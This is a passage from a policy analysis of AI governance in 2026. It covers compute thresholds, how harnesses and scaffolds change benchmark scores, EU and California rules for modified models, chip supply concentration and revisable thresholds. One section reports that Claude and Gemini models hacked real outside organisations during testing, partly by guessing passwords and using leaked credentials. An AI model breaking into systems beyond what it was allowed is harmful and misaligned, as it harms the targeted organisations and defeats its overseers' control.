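| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search and other tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Web browser | Over 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
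| Step-by-step reasoning in the prompt | Over 9 on several tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent that searches among possible actions | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the gains that could be estimated were more than fivefold. Even a fivefold gain is large for a compute threshold, because it would make a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP perform some dangerous task as well as one trained with 10^26, while hardly changing its recorded training compute.

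The gain applies only to the task measured. Toolformer had a translation tool and still did not translate significantly better. Teaching a model to follow instructions produced a gain above 3,900 on instruction-following and none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate because they compared results from other researchers' papers instead of running their own experiments. Some enhancements let a model do a job it could not do at all without them, such as running the chemistry robot, so no ratio can be calculated for them.

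The figures are also out of date for current models. They come from GPT-3 and other models that had little or no training in using tools or reasoning at length. Developers now train models to do both before release, so multiplying a 2026 model's training compute by 20 to allow for tools would count much of the gain twice. Davidson and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023, when they repeated the calculation for step-by-step prompting on newer models and found smaller gains.

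Their point about who can afford enhancements has lasted better. They estimated that the compute to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Fine-tuning with 0.1 per cent as much compute would cost about $50,000, which a very large number of companies and criminal groups could afford.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

The software around a frontier model, called a harness, can still make a large difference to how well the model performs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses at the model's launch in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other. The scores also depend on how many actions the model takes compared with people, so they are not the share of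 games solved.

Both tests used the same weights but different harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only its own written notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long conversation. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and when the conversation gets too long, it compresses the earlier part instead of dropping it.

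| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

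Astra performed better and cost less with the adapter at every setting. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, it scored 34 points higher than without the adapter at maximum effort. A safety tester who used only a neutral harness could therefore badly underestimate what a customer would get from OpenAI's ordinary product.

The adapter alone did not produce Astra's scores, though. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a July test of the same two memory features with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI ran that test itself, on a different set of games from the one behind Astra's headline scores, so the two models' results are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap between them is wide enough to suggest that most of Astra's advantage over Sol came from the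 model.

News reports did not separate the two effects. The technology site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it, like many others, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra got 62.7.

It is also doubtful that this counts as an enhancement after release. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and ChatGPT keeps that reasoning. The harness in the July comparison deleted it after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. By OpenAI's account, the two features restored the model's normal working conditions. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its explanation fits the results. The Astra scores are better evidence that a test can understate the abilities a model has at release than that someone improved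 the model later.

The 37-point difference should not be assumed to apply to other work either, because remembering earlier moves matters much more in a long game with hidden rules than in answering a short question about chemistry. ARC Prize notes that its games, unlike most real tasks, have fixed mechanics and definite goals. It plans to report results from both harnesses from now on.

### When a better scaffold adds little

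Companies have put a lot of work into commercial scaffolds for programming, but METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that these did not easily beat plain ones. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes about half the time. It compared Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with two general scaffolds of its own, resampling the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead.

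With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a simple loop of acting and observing in 50.7 per cent of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. When METR gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, the preliminary result barely changed.

This result may not carry over to ordinary use, because programmers usually check on Claude Code and Codex as they work, while METR's tests had no human user. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. METR's own scaffolds also provide tools and repeated attempts, so the comparison shows that an elaborate scaffold added little over a plain one. It does not measure how much either adds to a model on its own.

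Other results suggest that newer models depend less on the choice of scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent depending on its scaffold, while the later Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6. Some of this narrowing may come from the comparison itself, because the later range covers fewer scaffolds, mixes two models and is closer to the maximum score, where there is less room to improve. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites a score of about 74 per cent with a deliberately minimal scaffold, so a more complicated one could add fairly little on that test.

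But many recent measurements show that the scaffold can change a model's score substantially. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on SWE-bench Verified with xAI's own scaffold than with a common public one. On a harder version of the benchmark, six leading models were only 4.9 points apart when they all used the same scaffold. *Mingbird* (2026) cites an experiment with five models and three scaffolds on GAIA, a test of everyday assistant tasks, where changing the scaffold changed a single model's score by as much as 28 points.

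Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used published results for 18 models to study both cost and accuracy. In the strongest cases, a different scaffold reached the same score for about a hundredth of the price. After allowing for price and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. On GAIA, the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Claude Opus carried out the analysis under the researchers' direction, and they warn that specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to the tests they were built for.

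These findings are easier to reconcile if a poorly matched scaffold hurts a model's performance more than a sophisticated one improves it. METR compared scaffolds that suited the models fairly well, while ARC Prize's standard harness did not provide the memory that Astra was trained to use. The importance of a good match would also explain why the same scaffold can help one model and hurt another. If so, the most avoidable mistake for a regulator is to test a model with worse software than the model's customers have.

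Testers still can't try every scaffold people might build later. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, with safeguards starting somewhat below the dangerous level of ability. Nobody has a reliable way to set the size of the buffer, because changing the scaffold can make no difference on one test and a difference of 37 points on another. Goemans and colleagues describe developers moving to the narrower question of how much ability an actor with given resources could draw out of the model in a given time. This works reasonably well for a closed model, since the developer can retest it before the time is up and restrict access if necessary, but it works poorly for open weights, because people can keep improving a downloaded model indefinitely.

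### Legal tests for a modified model

Connecting a text-only frontier model to a web browser, a command line and a debugger may greatly change its abilities, particularly for finding software flaws, even without further training. Whether anyone must then reassess the model depends on which rule applies and who added the tools.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat anything a developer does to its model after the main pre-training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the model poses systemic risk, the original developer must assess the risks continuously, and the guidelines suggest more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before key decisions. Giving the model access to a command line would plausibly count as a key decision, although the developer would make that judgment first. The guidelines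 explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act and do not bind companies.

The answer changes if another company adds the tools, because that company takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. Connecting a browser and a debugger uses no training compute, so it would not meet the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says that the degree of change is judged case by case, so the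 Commission has some room to argue that adding the tools was a significant change.

Fine-tuning would rarely reach the limit either. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, another company would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP to modify it. Fine-tuning with 1 per cent of the original compute would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thirtieth of the limit. The most compute-intensive enhancement that Davidson and colleagues surveyed took about 10 per cent, which would still be below the limit. A company can at least work out in advance whether the test applies, and the many small firms that adapt models are not treated as model developers. But the test relies on training compute to detect changes that often need almost none.

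A company that does exceed the limit has duties related only to its modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). However, the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that if the original model posed systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

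California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The act sets no numerical threshold for substantial modification, and the text archived by the Emerging Technology Observatory does not define the phrase. Large frontier developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, and they must follow those frameworks. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they need not explain how they decide.

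Under SB 53, two large companies could add the same tools to similar models and have different duties. A company whose framework counts only changes to the weights would have nothing to report, while one whose framework counts any large improvement on dangerous-capability tests would have to publish a new report. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California makes in implementing the law. An outside company that added the tools would probably have no duties under the act, which defines a frontier developer by the computing power it uses for training.

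This vagueness is common outside California too. *Silent Updates* finds that AI governance frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without making clear when a developer must disclose a change or repeat its tests.

A manufacturer applying to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device can include a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Changes outside the plan may need a new review. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) separates changes that give a model new kinds of ability from those that only make it cheaper to run or adjust its style. It associates the first group with closer review of a device's intended use.

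In the same example, a plan could let the developer connect a browser once the model had passed specified tests, but adding a command line that the plan did not mention would require a new review. This approach deals with added tools more directly than the EU's or California's test. It suits a program that reads X-rays, because the program has a stated use and its manufacturer controls the updates. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and customers connect it to software the developer has never seen. The plan would not bind those customers unless the developer wrote similar limits into its terms of service and could detect when customers broke them.

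## Premises that held

Five premises that researchers stated between 2013 and 2024 still support policy arguments in late 2026, though some hold only in a weaker form. They have aged better than the premise that a model stays the same after testing.

### A concentrated supply of advanced chips

Hwang (2018) argued in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that governments would find it hard to control AI research, software or specialists, because researchers published openly, the tools were free, and more people learned to use them every year. He thought chips would be easier to control because they came from a few companies with large, fixed factories, and one advanced plant could cost $20 billion. He expected national rivalry over AI to become rivalry over the chip supply chain. Four years later, the United States restricted chip exports to China.

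*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) described the bottlenecks in more detail. The Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It needed machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML made them. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. Sastry and colleagues warned that all this could change.

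TSMC's position has strengthened so far. The table combines Hwang's figures with market shares from Chang and Huang's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026), Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

| Period | TSMC | Nearest competitor | SMIC (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
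| 2016 | 59% | GlobalFoundries, 11% | 6% |
| 2025 | 69.9% | Samsung, 7.2% | 5.3% |
| April to June 2026 | 72.5% | Samsung, 5.9% | 5.4% |

The 2016 figures come from a different research firm and leave out Samsung, so the rows are only roughly comparable. All the rows cover revenue from every chip made under contract, including old designs, and demand for AI has raised TSMC's prices. The table is so poor evidence of how many AI chips each company makes, but it gives no sign of a competitor catching up.

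The best evidence against the premise comes from China's work on lithography, the printing step. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* cites a Reuters report that Chinese engineers finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, partly from old ASML components. ASML's chief executive had said that year that China would need "many, many years" to get this far. The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

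James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that the prototype had still made no chips by August 2026, and puts Chinese output of lithography machines at about five a year, against ASML's 130. In October, Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) covered new Chinese claims of a breakthrough. China has also reportedly begun mass production of an older type of machine that uses 193-nanometre light instead of EUV's 13.5. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that EUV can print finer patterns in fewer steps, with less chance of error.

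The premise has held, but policies that depend on it may have little time to work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations for a regulator would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chip companies began in 2026, the counters would be in general use between about 2031 and 2034, after both dates for the first Chinese EUV chips. A few working chips would not end the concentration, since a factory needs many reliable machines. Concentration also doesn't guarantee control, because buyers can obtain restricted chips through third countries.

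### Dangerous abilities that developers find late

Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly and go undetected, both before and after a model's release. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that apparent jumps in ability can come from all-or-nothing scoring. Sastry and colleagues cite a reply to this objection. A score that gives partial credit may turn a jump into a smooth curve, but researchers have trouble knowing in advance which score will do so, and a curve drawn afterwards would not have warned anyone.

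The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that companies discover problems late. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs before it announced in July that Claude had hacked three outside organisations. Google reported in September, only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Google may have known earlier, so part of the four-month gap could be slow disclosure rather than slow discovery.

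These cases are weaker evidence that the abilities themselves were unforeseen. The companies were testing for hacking, so they suspected that their models could do it, but they had not expected the models to hack real targets. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two, which took no remarkable skill.

The jump in cyber ability that AISI saw in two closed models in April 2026 is a better candidate for an unforeseen ability. But it was unforeseen only if developers had expected a smaller jump, and checking that would require forecasts written before training. Late discovery is well supported, while the claim that dangerous abilities appear without warning remains plausible but has much less evidence.

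### Released weights

Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back if a danger emerges later, and nothing since has weakened that argument. Sastry and colleagues compare the difficulty of controlling copies with the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Ansari adds that a developer cannot repair a flaw in weights that other people hold, and that users can remove or forge the information about where a model came from.

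The serious objections are about what follows from this. The weights are useless without chips. Sastry and colleagues estimated that running a single copy of a frontier model might need a few dozen chips, while serving thousands of users took thousands of chips in data centres. A government could therefore stop a large commercial service from using a dangerous open model by putting pressure on cloud companies, but it could do much less about a small group with its own hardware.

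The premise has held completely, though Seger and colleagues took little risk in stating it, since it follows from how digital files work. It supports caution before release but does not show that governments can do nothing afterwards.

### Competition and voluntary restraint

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

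Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the second team, where e is the enmity between the teams, so it will cut safety whenever s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the lead halves, the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

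Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 resembles this result. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The pauses later that year are harder to reconcile with the premise. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. In September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that its researchers had raised. On 30 November Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. According to The National, Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

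Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the company was giving up roughly as much progress as it would have in twelve weeks then. Its February policy did not obviously require the delay.

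Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. One day's trading is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay, especially for a company listed less than two weeks earlier, but they evidently didn't expect it to ruin the business. The 2013 model leaves out investors, customers, courts and regulators, and a company may hold back because it fears how they would react to an accident.

Competition still affected how far Amodei would go. He rejected a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also asked Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using a frontier model to train its successors, which would slow both Anthropic and its competitors. In June he had already called for mandatory testing, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Both requests suggest he didn't think voluntary restraint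 was enough.

The premise has held in a moderate form. Competition limited how long companies paused and on what terms, but the stronger claim that no leading company would hold back on its own proved false in 2026.

### Large amounts of compute for research

Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that compute lets researchers run more experiments on new methods as well as train larger models. On this view, a frontier company needs a lot of compute even if none of its training runs is especially large.

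Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024. That would pay for about 70 runs of 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's optimistic price, and probably fewer at real prices. A regulator who saw only one model's final run would still miss nearly all of this research. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the model before it, but the company's researchers rapidly increased their use of coding agents afterward.

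Spending is imperfect evidence because it shows what companies believe they need, and they could be wrong. No leading company has tried to stay at the frontier with little compute. Companies a few months behind have managed with much less compute, helped by published methods, open weights and other companies' model outputs. The premise has held for organisations that advance the frontier, but it does not show that only they can build something dangerous.

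### Premises declared dead too early

The low reported cost of DeepSeek's V3 did not establish that compute no longer mattered much or that American chip controls had failed. Many commentators drew both conclusions when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

A more efficient training method is useful to everyone who learns it. If the method gets the same result from a tenth of the operations, a competitor with ten times as many chips can adopt it and train a much larger model. DeepSeek published its methods, so its better-equipped competitors could do this. Six months later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was still telling Congress that "this all runs through compute", as quoted in IT Brew's *Anthropic co-founder makes case for proliferation of AI systems* (2025). Clark was arguing for export controls that would hold back his company's Chinese competitors, so his statement alone is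 weak evidence.

V3 was also a poor test of the chip controls. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Chips remain useful for years, so a restriction takes effect gradually as the buyer's existing stock ages.

People had drawn a similar conclusion in 2023, when Huawei released phones with an advanced Chinese-made chip. Kwang and Lee report that that chip's late-2025 successor, then the most advanced chip made in China, performed about as well as the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone. But the critics of the controls were partly right. Amodei puts American models' lead over Chinese ones at six to twelve months at most, which is modest after four years of restrictions. Nobody knows how large the lead would have been without the controls.

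The claim that pre-training had "hit a wall" spread in late 2024, after the same disappointing reports that Ord started from. It confused a breakdown of the scaling curve with the diminishing returns that the curve itself predicts. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, the exponent b for compute is about 0.05, so ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. At Heim and Koessler's price, moving from 10^25 to 10^26 operations reduces the loss by 11 per cent for an extra $63 million. The next 11 per cent reduction costs an extra $630 million. A company could sensibly decide not to pay for that even if the curve still held.

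This is close to what happened when companies moved money into reasoning training, since GPT-4.5 had kept up with the older trend. In November 2026 Amodei presented the delay to pre-training as a significant concession, which suggests that Anthropic still considers the stage essential. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because pre-training comes first and delaying it delays every later stage, however much it contributes to the finished model.

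### Why some premises last longer

One explanation is that premises about incentives, supply and irreversibility outlast premises about numbers and ratios. This fits many of the failures, including the 195 MTOPS limit, the 40-bit key and the 1 per cent share for post-training, all of which engineers could exceed with their next product. A developer can change how it divides compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning in a single run, but replacing ASML means reproducing machines that took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

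There are clear counterexamples. In 1991 the American and Japanese governments relied on the supply of supercomputers being concentrated, and clusters of ordinary machines undermined that premise within ten years. Freeh's premise about incentives was a hope that companies would adopt key escrow, but most American companies refused. Hwang reports that the American share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity fell from 42 per cent in 1980 to 16 per cent in 2007, so the structure of this industry has changed before. Some numbers, meanwhile, have lasted, such as the 90-bit key length that Blaze and colleagues recommended, which left a generous margin for error.

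Some of the difference between the premises that held and those that failed comes from how precisely they were stated. "Chipmaking is concentrated" is true whether TSMC has 59 or 72.5 per cent of the market, while "TSMC has 59 per cent" went out of date almost immediately. The failed premises also hold up better when worded more loosely. Open models still trail closed ones, and models with more training compute still tend to be more capable. A vague premise lasts longer but is less useful to a legislator, because a law that applies above a threshold needs a number.

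Anyone who picks out lasting premises in 2026 already knows which ones lasted, and can describe them in ways that make them look alike. A fairer test uses a set of premises that one group wrote down together before anyone knew which would last. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons why governments could control compute: large AI data centres were detectable, suppliers could exclude people from using chips, computing power was easy to quantify, and the supply chain was concentrated. None of these depends on a particular figure, so if the simple explanation is right, all four should have lasted.

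The supply of compute is still concentrated. It is also still mostly possible to exclude people from using it, although Amodei asked Congress in November 2026 to block Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. Compute is now easier to quantify for chips than for models. An inspector can still count chips, but researchers disagree about which operations to include in a model's training total.

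The ability to detect large training runs may weaken next. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. One such project exchanged results between sites only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic harder to recognise as training. These models are still small, since training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. It is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier models. Ansari thinks that if it does, governments could lose the ability to spot frontier training within a decade.

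Four premises are too few to calculate a failure rate, but two of them weakened in less than three years, so a premise about structure won't necessarily last. Whether it lasts also depends on who has a reason to change the facts behind it. Sastry and colleagues recorded a worry that export controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own advanced chips, and the reply that China had started long before. Hwang's history supports the reply. In 2014, eight years before the controls, the Chinese government adopted a plan to lead the semiconductor industry by 2030, backed by $100 billion to $150 billion of public and private investment.

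## Rules that provide for their own revision

A law that applies above a compute threshold has to set a number, which may go out of date long before the rest of the law. Legislators can prepare for this by authorizing someone to change the number, choosing a threshold that adjusts automatically, or using a trigger that doesn't depend on compute.

### The Commission's power over the EU threshold

The EU AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for updating the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The Commission judges whether a change is necessary and would make it through a delegated act, which changes a detail of an EU law without reopening the law itself.

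The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026, although some governments had been asking for a change for at least a year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that the Commission would brief member states in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to cross 10^25 within months.

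Part of the difficulty is that the Act does not specify how many models the threshold should cover. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggested aiming for the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing the figure regularly. They also noted that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. They wrote that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

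By that standard, there is a case for leaving the number alone. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, used Epoch AI's data to count three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These roughly eighteen models are not the eighteen most advanced, since they include GPT-4.5, which newer models had long since passed. The count also omits models whose compute Epoch AI cannot estimate.

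The Commission can designate an individual model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk without changing the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. But somebody has to notice the model first, since its training compute alone doesn't require the developer to notify the Commission.

### Two designs in California

Under the text of SB 1047 archived by AGORA, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute thresholds for both new and fine-tuned models from January 2027. If it adopted no regulation, the original thresholds would have stayed in force, so the law would always have had thresholds. But an agency short of time or expertise could have left outdated ones in place by doing nothing. The governor vetoed the bill, so the arrangement was never tried.

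The agency's power was also narrower than it looked, because the bill fixed the separate $100 million cost condition and adjusted it only for inflation. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, lowering the compute threshold would have covered no more models, because any run below 10^26 would have cost less than $100 million. In his veto message, quoted by CSIS, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill targeted, but the agency had no power to add models that fell below the cost condition.

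SB 53's drafters removed the Attorney General's power to adjust its definitions, but that power may have been modest anyway. CSIS quotes another abandoned clause, which covered what would happen if the Attorney General found that smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could only have sent the legislature a proposal and waited for a new law.

California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the act's definitions of frontier models and their developers each year and advise the legislature on any changes, with the first report due by 1 January 2027 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The department cannot change the definitions itself, and the legislature can ignore its advice. But the department can recommend replacing training compute with a better measure, while SB 1047's agency could only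 have changed the amount of compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested around the time of his veto of SB 1047, had advised policymakers to allow for changing the metric as well as the threshold (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

### Expiry dates

If a rule has an expiry date, officials cannot keep an old threshold by doing nothing. The 1996 allowance for 56-bit encryption exports lasted two years, and the Bureau of Export Administration's replacement took effect on the last day. Companies would otherwise have lost permission to export those products, so they had a reason to want a replacement in time. But if an AI safety law lapsed, companies would be freed from their duties under it, so those that disliked the law could benefit from delaying its renewal.

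The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* describes the original plan, which would have let the Commission extend the deadlines. Instead, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force six days before the old deadline, set new fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates do not depend on the standards, so companies should not count on another extension. Fixed dates let companies plan with more confidence, but if the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between enforcing the duties without them and passing another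 amendment.

### A threshold relative to the largest training run

A fixed threshold covers more models as developers use more compute. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Epoch AI was tracking only three such models in May 2026, so the projection may be too high, or developers may be disclosing too little for an accurate count.

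A relative threshold avoids this growth in the number of models covered by applying, for example, only to models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest known run. The number covered then depends on how many developers stay close to the leader. The AI Diffusion Rule similarly exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so the exemption would expand as open models improved.

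The table shows how such a threshold would move if the largest run is 10^27 FLOP in late 2026, as Sacks estimated, and grows fourfold a year. The last column tracks an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP at the start, assuming methods improve threefold a year.

| Date | Largest run | Threshold at a tenth | Compute needed for the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Late 2027 | 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
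| Late 2028 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

After two years, the threshold is 144 times the compute the ability requires. A relative threshold suits a law about unfamiliar dangers, which are likely to appear first in the largest models. For a known danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, the threshold rises when it should fall.

Officials would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer doesn't have to publish. If they used Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 instead of Sacks's figure, the threshold would be half as high. One company could raise the threshold for all its competitors with one huge, wasteful run. Unless the law kept it covered, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 would drop out of the rules within about six months without having become any safer.

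### Rules for companies

A rule that applies to companies doesn't require deciding which operations belong to which model, and it can cover models that a company never releases. Officials would need accounts that separate AI spending from other spending, and they would have to update the dollar thresholds. SB 53 partly takes this approach with its revenue test, as does Anthropic's framework with its spending test, but both also apply only to companies with a large training run.

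Bommasani and colleagues advised against generic tests of company size. They wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might count as relatively small by headcount, and that DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build an influential model. A test based on the size of the whole business might also cover large firms in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

These objections apply much more to headcount than to AI spending. OpenAI's annualized revenue has passed $40 billion, so a revenue test would no longer miss it, and a test of AI spending would exclude a bank that runs a few trials. Neither test would reliably catch a small company that distils a stronger model or improves an open one. The company approach is therefore best for supervising organisations that advance the frontier, and another rule is needed for those that catch up at low cost.

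### Capability tests as triggers

A capability trigger applies a duty when a model passes a test, such as finding serious flaws in software. Bommasani and colleagues thought tests of risk suited the purpose of safety policy better than compute did. But nobody can run the tests until the model exists, so the tests cannot trigger duties that should begin before training. Officials also need access to the model, or a tester they trust. Bommasani and colleagues say earlier AI regulation in New York showed that if companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may decide that it doesn't.

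The AI Act already uses a capability standard, "high impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a way to measure them. Officials would use principal components analysis, a statistical method, to combine models' scores on a varied set of benchmarks into one or a few scales that capture most of the differences between models. They could then compare a new model with the leaders on those scales. This works because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others, but it could miss a specialised model with a single dangerous ability.

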